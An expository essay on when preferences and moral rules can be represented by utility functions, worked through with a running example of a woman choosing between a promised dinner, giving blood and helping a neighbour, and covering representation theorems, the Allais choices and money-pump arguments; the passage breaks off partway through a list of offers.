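# Can inconsistent preferences or moral rules be represented by a utility function?

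## Preferences, rules, rankings and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, philosophers use them to state theories of rational choice, and researchers fit them to the answers of language models. They are useful because one list of numbers can stand in for a very long list of separate judgments. But most people would describe their own values as a handful of rules with exceptions.

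Imagine a woman, Ruth, who lives by a few such rules. She keeps her promises. She will break a promise if that is what it takes to save a life. She helps neighbours who ask, unless she has promised the time to someone else, and when nobody has a claim on her she does as she likes. One evening she is due to have dinner with a friend. The hospital rings, because a patient will die without blood of Ruth's rare group. A neighbour wants help carrying a wardrobe upstairs, and Ruth is tired and would quite like to stay in. She has time for only one of four things:

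- Hospital: she gives blood, the patient lives, and she misses the dinner.
- Dinner: she keeps her promise, and the patient dies.
- Neighbour: she carries the wardrobe and misses the dinner, and the patient dies.
- Home: she stays in and misses the dinner, and the patient dies.

Do her rules follow from a single ranking of these outcomes? Moral philosophers have long argued over similar cases. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), Ross accepted that one may break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. His opponents took this to show that what really matters is how much good an act produces, but Ross thought duties could explain the same judgment. Since both sides agreed about what to do, the judgment alone could not settle whether it came from a ranking of outcomes or a set of duties.

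### From preferences to numbers

A preference relation describes how an agent compares options, two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "at least as preferable as" as the basic comparison. If Ruth finds Dinner at least as preferable as Neighbour, but not the reverse, she strictly prefers Dinner. If she finds each at least as preferable as the other, they tie.

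Ruth's preferences are complete if she can compare all six pairs among the four options, ties allowed. They are transitive if, when she holds Hospital at least as good as Dinner and Dinner at least as good as Neighbour, she also holds Hospital at least as good as Neighbour, and the same holds for any other three options. A ranking is a preference relation with both properties. Ruth's rules produce a ranking here, even though her rule about promises has an exception. Saving a life comes first, the promise comes before the favour, and if she is going to miss the dinner anyway, she would rather help the neighbour than stay in. Her order is therefore Hospital, Dinner, Neighbour, Home.

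We can number a ranking like this by giving each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Hospital gets 4, Dinner 3, Neighbour 2 and Home 1. (If Neighbour and Home tied, both would get 2.) This method works for any finite ranking. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as every option counted in B's score, so A's score counts all of those options too. It also counts A itself, which B's score does not, so A's score is higher. Conversely, any preferences that numbers match must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. For a finite set of options, then, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences form a ranking.

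Now give Ruth a cold. The hospital will not take her blood, which leaves three options, and she considers them in pairs. A promise comes before a favour, so she prefers Dinner to Neighbour. A neighbour's need comes before her own comfort, so she prefers Neighbour to Home. But an ill person's rest comes before a merely social occasion, so she prefers Home to Dinner. This is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. A utility function u would have to satisfy

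u(Dinner) > u(Neighbour) > u(Home) > u(Dinner),

which makes Dinner's number greater than itself. No choice of numbers can do that.

Four options make six pairs, so there are 64 ways to state a strict preference on every pair. Only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 are inconsistent because each contains a cycle.

Each of Ruth's three judgments sounds reasonable, and each rests on a different consideration. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of three academic jobs in 1955: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer the higher rank when it costs you only $500, but you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. These preferences form a cycle, and one could sum them up as a single rule with a single exception: take the higher rank unless the difference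 in pay is large. So an exception can be harmless, as it was for Ruth's promise, or it can create a cycle.

### When the size of the numbers matters

The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of Ruth's preferences. She could replace the 4 with 100 and the new numbers would match her preferences just as well. Numbers of this kind are called ordinal utilities.

They stop being enough once there is risk. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the transfusion may come too late, so that going to the hospital gives an even chance of saving the patient. If it fails, Ruth has missed the dinner for nothing, which for simplicity we can count as no better or worse than Home. Her choice is then between Dinner for certain and a lottery with a one-half chance of Hospital and a one-half chance of Home. The natural way to score a lottery is by its expected utility,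 the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. With ordinal numbers the answer depends on which labels she happened to pick:

| | Scores by counting | Same order, other scores | Scores fixed by lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| Dinner | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Neighbour | 2 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Home | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of Hospital or Home | 2.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 |

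The lottery ranks below Dinner on the counting scores and far above it in the other two columns. The counting scores contain no mistake, but they don't measure how much more Ruth cares about a life than about a dinner, and an average depends on that difference.

The last column comes from a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of an option in between is the chance of getting the best option, with the worst as the alternative, that would be exactly as good as that option. If Ruth would give up a guaranteed dinner for any chance of saving the patient above one in a hundred, but for nothing lower, Dinner gets 0.01. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok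 exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4.

On this scale, the sizes of differences are meaningful. The step from Dinner up to Hospital is 99 times the step from Home up to Dinner. This ratio stays the same if Ruth multiplies all her utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them, just as ratios of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The scale still has no natural zero, and the method doesn't let us compare Ruth's 0.01 with her friend's. The method also assumes that Ruth judges lotteries by their average utility, which is true only if her preferences meet further conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in a theorem.

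### What a representation describes

Ruth follows rules and has never thought about these numbers. A utility function that matches her preferences represents them in the sense that she chooses *as if* she were looking for the highest number, whatever she is actually thinking. Whether an agent has a representation therefore depends on the pattern of its preferences. An agent that follows rules can have one. Calculating doesn't guarantee one, because an agent's calculations may come out differently from one comparison to the next.

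Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as mere representations of preferences. Okasha prefers the psychological reading for describing how people behave, but argues that the economists' reading is necessary for normative work.

A utility function that fits an agent's preferences may not describe how the agent chooses. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that whenever an agent's preferences fit maximising expected utility, they also fit maximising some other quantity, combined with degrees of belief that do not behave like probabilities. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological theories or the same theory in different notation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems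 and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that we cannot use representation theorems to determine an agent's utilities or to show that anyone ought to maximise them.

The modest reading is enough for asking whether a utility function exists, and it also applies to agents whose inner life is unknown or absent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) adopt it for language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. When they say a model has preferences, they mean only that its behaviour can be explained as if preference orderings had generated it.

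### Cycles, gaps and shifting choices

People call preferences "inconsistent" when they show any of three different patterns. Ruth with a cold is an example of one of them, the cycle. Another example from Gustafsson involves coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. You can't taste a difference of one lump, so you prefer the less sugary of two cups that differ by one lump. But you can taste a difference of two lumps and you have a sweet tooth, so you prefer three lumps to one. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly tended to pick the old woman over the athlete. The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit people who have them through a series of swaps, called a money pump.

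A gap is a pair of options that the agent does not compare at all. It is easy to confuse with a tie, because in both cases the agent has no preference. Gustafsson distinguishes them by making one option slightly worse. Suppose Ruth has no preference between Dinner and Neighbour, and then learns that the restaurant has only a noisy table by the kitchen. If the two options were tied, she should now prefer Neighbour. If she still has no preference, the pair is a gap.

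Equal numbers cannot represent this. The good dinner and the noisy one would both need Neighbour's number, and therefore the same number as each other, but Ruth prefers the good one. Numbers can still represent her preferences more loosely. An option she prefers always gets a higher number, but a higher number does not always mean that she prefers it.

Some gaps in an agent's preferences close when the agent thinks a little harder. Others may never close, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda as a possible example. Many philosophers do not consider gaps irrational, provided that the agent could fill them without breaking transitivity. Ruth can fill a gap by adding a judgment to the ones she already has, but to remove a cycle she has to give one up.

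Gaps in preferences are also hard to detect from an agent's behavior. If "preference" just means what an agent chooses, and the agent must choose between every pair of options, its preferences are automatically complete. If preferences are judgments, however, we also need to know whether the choice reflected a judgment or was arbitrary.

In the remaining pattern, choices change with the menu or the wording. In a well-known example, a dinner guest called Erna can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. Her choice from the smaller menu requires u(nothing) > u(apple), and her choice from the larger one requires the opposite. Her pairwise preferences contain no cycle and she can always decide, but no fixed ranking of apple, orange and nothing fits both choices. Most people would say that Erna is perfectly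 sensible and that "taking an apple" doesn't fully describe what she is choosing. It is harder to say whether one may always make an agent's choices consistent by describing the options more fully.

Preferences that change with the wording are harder to defend, since the options stay the same. They can also appear cyclic if each comparison is worded differently. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues presented every pair to their models in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels. They still found significant intransitivity when they held the wording and order fixed, so changes in wording or order cannot fully explain it.

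### Exceptions and conflicts

Ruth's two rules about promises leave open whether, when the hospital rings, her promise still counts for something or no longer applies.

In *Moral Principles*, Knoks builds a formal model of each answer using a similar case, in which someone on the way to a promised dinner finds a child drowning in a pond. One view treats the case as an exception. The rule is to keep your promise unless a child needs saving, so the rule doesn't apply here. The other view treats the case as a conflict in which both rules apply, but the rule about helping outweighs the rule about promises. On both views, you ought to save the child.

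If someone extracted a promise from you by threatening violence, the promise seems to have no force at all, rather than some force that other considerations outweigh. Unlike a weight, an "unless" clause in the rule about keeping promises captures this.

For many purposes, though, one can translate between the two. To turn weights into clauses, one adds to each rule's "unless" clause the conditions that trigger any opposing rule at least as strong. Knoks proves that the result gives the same verdicts as the original weights, and that one can also turn clauses into weights if the clauses mention only the triggers of opposing rules. The clause about threats does not meet this condition, because a threat cancels the promise rather than giving you a competing duty.

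Lawyers draw the line slightly differently. *Exceptions in International Law* (Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena, 2020) defines an exception as a case that meets a rule's conditions but to which the rule is not applied, even though the rule remains valid. For example, the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force but lets the Security Council authorise it. Hage and colleagues treat conflict between rules as one of the main reasons for making exceptions, which fits Ruth's case fairly well. She presumably noticed that keeping a promise could conflict with saving a life, decided which mattered more, and wrote the answer into her rule.

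However, settling conflicts one at a time does not guarantee a ranking. Knoks assumes that the weights of the rules are transitive within any one situation but allows them to change between situations, so Ruth's cycle is still possible. When she had a cold, each of her three comparisons had a clear winner, and if she had faced them on different evenings, she might never have noticed a problem.

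## Theorems on which preferences have a utility function

Ruth had only four options, and any ranking of a finite number of options has a utility function. But many choices involve infinitely many options. For example, a flat can be any distance from the hospital. Some rankings of infinitely many options have no utility function, and the conditions for having one are stricter still when the options involve risk.

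### Sure outcomes

Suppose first that the set of options is countable, meaning that we can put them in a list, even if the list never ends. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the real numbers are not, because any list of them leaves some out.

With an endless list, an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others, so we can no longer score it by counting them. Instead, we give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An option's score is the total weight of the options it is at least as good as, including itself. This total never exceeds 1. A strictly preferred option always scores higher, by the same reasoning as for a finite ranking. Every ranking of countably many options therefore has a utility function. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* proves the same result by going down the list and giving each new option a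 number that fits among those already assigned. This is always possible because another number lies between any two.

The exact condition for larger sets goes back to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff and the economist Gérard Debreu. A ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, x is at least as good as some benchmark z and z is at least as good as y. (The benchmark may be x or y itself.) For example, if someone simply prefers more money to less, and any real amount is possible, the amounts that can be written as fractions can serve as benchmarks.

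Benchmarks are enough because we can use them to score every option. We give the benchmarks weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A benchmark's weight counts once toward an option's score if the two are equally good, and twice if the option is strictly better. When the agent strictly prefers x to y, the benchmark between them adds more to x's score than to y's, and every other benchmark adds at least as much to x's score as to y's, so x scores higher.

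Lexical priority can fail this condition. Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat and wants to live as close to the hospital as possible. She likes balconies, but only lets a balcony decide between two flats at exactly the same distance. Here is Dean's proof that no utility function represents a ranking of this kind, applied to Ruth's flats:

1. Suppose a utility function u exists. At each distance, the flat with a balcony has a higher number than the flat without one, so the two numbers mark out an interval.
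2. Even without a balcony, a closer flat beats a more distant flat that has one. The interval for the closer distance therefore lies entirely above the interval for the greater distance, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction. Since the intervals don't overlap, each distance has a fraction of its own.
4. There are only countably many fractions but uncountably many distances, so u cannot exist.

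In terms of benchmarks, nothing falls strictly between the two flats at a given distance, so each distance would need its own benchmark.

Ruth's ranking also contains a jump. She prefers a flat without a balcony at 499 metres, 499.9 metres or 499.99 metres to a flat with a balcony at 500 metres, but if both flats are at exactly 500 metres, she prefers the one with the balcony. Debreu proved that a complete and transitive ranking of bundles of continuous quantities has a continuous utility function if it has no jumps of this kind.

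The counterexample depends on Ruth caring about arbitrarily small differences in distance. If she measures distance only to the nearest metre, the set of flats is countable and a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a cinema-goer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With 40 rows of 50 seats, the utilities run from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best.

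Even an unlimited quantity can come second. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by the number of lives saved, n, and uses an amount of money, m, only to break ties. The function

u = n + m/(1 + m)

represents this ranking. The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of money can make up for one life. For sure outcomes, then, a single number can express an absolute priority, as long as the first value comes in whole units.

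When single numbers can't represent a ranking, lists of numbers can. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that every ranking of any set can be represented this way. The lists are compared like words in a dictionary, so the first entry decides and later entries only break ties. Each of Ruth's flats needs a list of two numbers, one for closeness and one for the balcony.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

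For choices under risk, we want more than a number for each lottery. We want numbers for the outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences for which this is possible. They must satisfy four axioms, which apply to any lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness and transitivity: the agent's preferences form a ranking of all lotteries.
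- Independence: p is at least as good as q if and only if a chance of p, with r otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of q, with r otherwise. This holds for every chance above zero.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, there is some chance of p, with r otherwise, that ties with q.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p is at least as good as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's.

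The result depends mainly on the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss gives you r on heads whatever you choose, and either p or q on tails, depending on your choice. Under the axiom, you can ignore heads and choose as if you were comparing p with q. A similar rule would be absurd for ingredients. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences obey it for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. The cases differ because milk changes how sugar tastes, while the two results of a coin toss never happen together.

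The proof for finitely many outcomes shows how to build the utility function. For example, a patient with a badly infected leg might face four possible outcomes: full recovery, a limp, losing the leg, and death.

We can scale these outcomes as we did Ruth's, with full recovery at 1 and death at 0. Continuity guarantees that the patient is indifferent between the limp and a gamble with some chance of full recovery and death otherwise. Independence implies that only one chance fits, because a gamble with a higher chance of full recovery is always better. If that chance is 98%, the limp has a utility of 0.98. If the patient is indifferent between losing the leg and a gamble with an 80% chance of full recovery, losing the leg has a utility of 0.8.

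Surgery would leave the patient with an even chance of a limp or of losing the leg. By independence, we can replace the limp with the gamble that ties with it, and do the same for losing the leg, without making the surgery any better or worse. After both replacements only full recovery and death remain, and the chance of full recovery is

½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.89.

This is also the expected utility of the surgery. A drug that offers a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.9, so the patient should narrowly prefer the drug. Every lottery over the four outcomes reduces to some chance of full recovery in the same way, and the patient prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance. This argument requires that the patient care only about the final probabilities, however many stages a gamble has.

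As with Ruth's utilities, we can multiply all of these by a positive number or add a constant without changing any choice. Any utility function v for this patient must be such a rescaling. Once we choose v(full recovery) and v(death), the tie at 98% means that v(limp) must be 0.98 of the way from v(death) to v(full recovery). The tie for losing the leg fixes its value in the same way.

The proof is elementary enough for a computer to check, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a version in the proof assistant Lean 4.

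The theorem takes probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a counterpart that derives both a utility function and the agent's degrees of belief from preferences among acts, using a longer list of axioms.

### Without continuity: lists of numbers

Ruth was willing to give up a guaranteed dinner for any chance above one in a hundred of saving the patient. If she were instead willing to give it up for any chance at all, her preferences would violate continuity, and dinner would have no place on the scale from 0 to 1. Its utility would have to be above 0, because she prefers dinner to Home, but below every positive number, because she prefers every positive chance of saving the patient to dinner.

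No function on lotteries represents this Ruth's preferences, even if the function need not be an average. Chances of survival vary continuously, so if dinner only breaks ties between equal chances, the argument about flats and balconies applies unchanged. The formula for lives and money fails here for the same reason. It ranks sure outcomes correctly, but if lotteries are ranked by its average, a large enough difference in money outweighs a small enough chance of saving a life.

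Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome can be given a list of utilities. To compare two lotteries, we average each entry separately and compare the first averages, moving to the next entry only if they tie. The strict Ruth needs just two entries, one for the chance that the patient lives and one for whether Ruth gets her dinner. The list is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) states the general version, in which the list may be infinitely long.

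*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies this to systems that must put safety first. It assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one, while preferences among the safe lotteries still satisfy all four axioms. Two entries again suffice, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid gives up a high reward on its right because the route to the left is less risky. From a different square, where both routes are equally risky, it goes right and takes the reward.

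We can change the numbers in these lists in more ways than we can change ordinary utilities and still represent the same preferences. Besides rescaling each entry, we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, because the later entry only matters when the earlier ones tie.

Some people understand absolute moral rules as priorities of this kind, but no finite set of choices can show that an agent has one. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. If Ruth skips dinner for a one-in-a-million chance of saving the patient, her dinner may matter infinitely less to her than the patient's life, or it may just have less than a millionth of the utility.

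### Without completeness: several utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms except completeness, a set of utility functions can represent them, rather than just one. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions favour the first lottery and others favour the second, the agent's preferences have a gap and do not rank the two. The theorem, which Hara and colleagues restate, uses a somewhat stronger form of continuity and covers any finite set of outcomes. McCarthy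 and colleagues show that weaker continuity conditions do not guarantee such a set of functions in some very large spaces of options.

Two functions are enough to represent Ruth's gap between dinner and helping her neighbour, noisy table included:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, good table | 2 | 1 |
| Dinner, noisy table | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Neighbour | 1 | 2 |
| Splitting the evening | 1.2 | 1.2 |

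Both functions rank the good table above the noisy one, but one ranks Neighbour above both dinners and the other ranks it below both. So Ruth prefers the good table to the noisy one and has no preference between Neighbour and either dinner.

The last row leads to a more surprising result. Ruth also has no preference between splitting the evening and either spending all of it on dinner at the good table or spending all of it on her neighbour. But a coin toss between those last two options has an expected utility of 1.5 on both functions, so she prefers it to splitting the evening. Whichever way the coin lands, she gets something she does not prefer to splitting the evening.

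Aumann had used a single utility function and the looser kind of representation, in which a higher number does not always mean a preference. For Ruth, a mixture of 60% of the first function and 40% of the second gives 1.6 to dinner at the good table, 1.5 to dinner at the noisy table and 1.4 to Neighbour. An equal mixture gives 1.5, 1.4 and 1.5. Both mixtures rank the good table above the noisy one, as Ruth does. The first also ranks the noisy table above Neighbour and the second ranks it below, though Ruth has made neither judgment. Aumann (1964) later corrected one of the theorems in his original paper, which holds only if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

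An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore choose by maximising expected utility without ever acting against a strict preference. But it must pick a particular utility function, and its preferences don't determine which one.

### Without independence: the Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that violates independence. We can set them out as a lottery with 100 tickets, of which you will draw one at random. The table gives your winnings:

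| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are about the same and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under independence, the other 89 tickets don't matter, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

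No utility function can give these choices by averaging. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and choosing D over C requires exactly the reverse.

Still, these preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose you score each lottery by squaring the chance of winning at least $1 million, squaring the chance of winning $5 million, and adding the two. A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and D scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. So you would choose A over B and D over C. Every lottery over these prizes has a score, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The scores are an ordinal utility function for lotteries, but they aren't averages of utilities for the prizes.

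Whether someone who makes the Allais choices "has a utility function" therefore depends on what we mean. They can have one if it only needs to assign a number to each option as a whole. Working out the value of a risky option from the values of its possible outcomes, as a forecaster of someone's choices often would, requires the independence axiom. Hara and colleagues note that most attempts to generalise expected utility theory have weakened this axiom, largely because of Allais's example.

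### Without transitivity: cycles and groups of functions

If preferences are not transitive, they don't form a ranking, so no utility function can represent them. Hara and colleagues found that if the other three axioms hold, the preferences can still be represented by several groups of utility functions, where any two groups share at least one function. The agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when every function in at least one group gives p a higher expected utility than q.

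Majority voting works like this, and it can reproduce the cycle that Ruth had when she was ill. Suppose she has three considerations, each with its own order:

- Promises: Dinner, Neighbour, Home.
- Her neighbour's needs: Neighbour, Home, Dinner.
- Her own health: Home, Dinner, Neighbour.

If Ruth prefers whichever option is better on at least two of the three considerations, she prefers Dinner to Neighbour, Neighbour to Home, and Home to Dinner. Each consideration has a utility function, and the cycle comes from how she combines them.

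Transitivity can also fail without a strict cycle. In an example from Hara and colleagues, an agent has two utility functions for money, the amount and the amount squared, and considers one option at least as good as another if either function gives it an equal or higher average value. The options are a certain $50, a certain $60, and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The $50 is at least as good as the coin toss, because both average $50. The coin toss is at least as good as the $60, because its average square is 5,000 and the square of 60 is 3,600. But the agent strictly prefers $60 to $50, because both functions rank it higher.

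An agent like this is much closer to having a utility function than Ruth is. Hara and colleagues prove that if the other three axioms hold and there are no strict cycles, all the groups share at least one function. An agent that maximises this function's expected value never chooses a lottery when it strictly prefers an available alternative. Like Aumann's function for an agent with gaps, this function respects all of the agent's strict preferences but adds some that the agent doesn't have. No function can respect all of an agent's strict preferences if they contain a cycle.

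### From axioms to requirements

The axioms are about preferences, not rules or exceptions. To find out whether a set of moral rules has a utility function, we have to work out which preferences the rules produce and check whether those preferences satisfy the axioms.

The theorems also place almost no limits on what an agent wants. Someone who would rather see patients die than recover can satisfy all four axioms. Andrews proposes testing language models with representation theorems, including Afriat's theorem on how consumers spend their budgets, and makes the same point about the models. If a model's answers satisfy the axioms of such a theorem, no further test of the same answers can show that they are inconsistent, but the objective that fits them could still be terrible.

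The theorems also don't show that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they can be represented by expected utility. Someone who finds independence obvious therefore has a reason to reconsider the Allais choices, while someone who has thought about those choices and stands by them has a reason to reject independence and can still accept the proof. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson cites existing proofs that the axioms entail expected utility theory and devotes the book to whether violating them would leave an agent worse off.

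## Arguments that inconsistent agents can be exploited

When Ruth had a cold, she preferred Dinner to Neighbour, Neighbour to Home, and Home to Dinner. Even if she accepts the proof that no utility function represents these preferences, she may ask what harm that does her. The usual answer is the money pump. Someone who knew her preferences could offer her a series of swaps, each of which she would gladly pay for, and leave her with what she had at the start but less money. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published an early example in 1955, and philosophers have since built similar arguments against gaps in preferences and against violations of independence.

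### Pumping a cycle

The 1955 example is the one about three academic jobs, in which you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines a dean who has already offered you the full professorship and now charges $20 for each change of contract:

| You give up | You receive | Total paid |
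|---|---|---|
| Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
| Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

You have the contract you started with, the dean has $60, and he can begin again. You would lose money even if only one of the trades required a payment. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), someone pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom.

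The pump works only under certain assumptions:

- You would pay at least a little to get an option you prefer.
- Your preferences stay the same throughout, and the contract you get back is worth as much to you as the one you gave up.
- You judge each swap as if it were the last.
- The dean makes these offers in this order.

To conclude that your preferences are irrational, we also need to assume that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would lead you to do this in even one possible situation. Gustafsson defends the last assumption on the grounds that whether you are rational should not depend on whom you happen to meet. If that is right, cyclic preferences are irrational however rare such deans are. But their rarity does affect how much a cycle will actually cost someone, since a person who never meets a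 dean loses nothing.

The easiest assumption to attack is that you judge each swap as if it were the last. If the dean knows the whole series and you don't, you may lose money because he is better informed, rather than because your preferences are defective. Suppose instead that you know all three offers in advance and reason backwards. You would accept the last offer, because you prefer the full professorship to the associate one. Accepting the associate professorship would therefore lead you back to the full professorship, $60 poorer, and you would rather stay an assistant professor. So you pay $20 for the assistant professorship, which you prefer to your original contract, and stop there.

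Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the offers. The dean now announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. If you refused, swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. If you refused again, swap it for the assistant professorship, also free of charge.

If you refuse all three offers, you keep the full professorship and pay nothing. But you would accept the assistant professorship if you got that far. So when the dean offers the associate professorship, you are choosing between associate and assistant, and you would take associate. At the start, you are therefore choosing between a full professorship minus $20 and an associate professorship, and you pay the $20 even though you foresee the later offers. If your preferences stay the same when small sums are added to every option, the dean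 can extend the scheme until you pay more than a million dollars.

One might object that paying is sensible, given what you would do later. Gustafsson agrees that it is, but he blames the preferences because they stop you from refusing all three offers.

Another objection is that even someone with sensible preferences can lose out in an endless series of trades. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering you more money, but takes it all back with a penalty if you never stop accepting. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight could not be required to accept every offer. If it expected to accept them all, it would foresee the loss and refuse the first one.

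### Cycles or full transitivity?

An agent must have transitive preferences to have a utility function, and preferences without cycles can still be intransitive. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic money pump works against agents with cycles of strict preference but not against those who violate transitivity in other ways.

For example, if you now judge the three cups of coffee from earlier only by taste and price, one lump of sugar ties with two and two lumps tie with three, because you can't taste the difference, but you still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences are not transitive, but they contain no strict cycle, and nobody can charge you for swapping one cup for another that is only as good.

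Gustafsson avoids this problem by adding small prices. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost one cent and three lumps cost two cents. You prefer three lumps to one because the difference in taste is worth two cents to you. But you prefer one lump to two, and two to three, because in each case you can't taste the difference and the smaller number is cheaper. These preferences form a cycle, so the dean's scheme works.

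This assumes that a cent always breaks a tie, which is itself a special case of transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges. He therefore gives another argument, which uses gambles. Imagine drawing a ball from an urn, with the colour deciding how many lumps you get:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Gamble 3 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

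Gamble 1 is as good as Gamble 2 if the ball is red or white, and better if it is blue. If you prefer one gamble to another when it is never worse and sometimes better, you prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. For the same reason, you prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1, so your preferences again form a cycle.

Both arguments deal with ties, but transitivity can also fail because of a gap. Suppose Ruth prefers Dinner to Neighbour and Neighbour to Home but cannot compare Dinner with Home. A trader might let her choose between Dinner and Home, hoping she picks Home. He could then charge her a penny to swap Home for Neighbour and another penny to swap Neighbour for Dinner. But if Ruth foresees this, she knows that choosing Home would leave her with Dinner and two pennies less, so she chooses Dinner immediately.

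The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this reply in 2023 to argue that money pumps rule out cycles without establishing full transitivity. A critic answered that Ruth would then pay a penny to choose Dinner at the start, just to avoid having more options later, although she might have chosen Home if there were no later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that Ruth still never ends up with something worse than another option she had. Whether money pumps establish transitivity therefore depends on whether they can rule out gaps. Gustafsson's own argument for transitivity assumes completeness, which he defends separately.

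### Pumping a gap

Ruth still had a gap between Dinner and Neighbour when she learned that only a noisy table was free. Suppose that she has booked the good table. A trader offers her the chance to help her neighbour instead, and since she has no preference, she may accept. The trader then offers her dinner at the noisy table. She has no preference between that and helping her neighbour, so she may accept again. She ends up at the noisy table, though she could have kept the good one.

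Ruth's preferences allowed both swaps but required neither. She might have stopped after the first, and then the trader would simply have exchanged one thing for another. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore contains a scheme that is meant to force her to pay. As before, accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the good table.
2. Pay $2 and keep the good table.
3. Give up dinner and help the neighbour.
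4. Give up dinner and help the neighbour in the rain.

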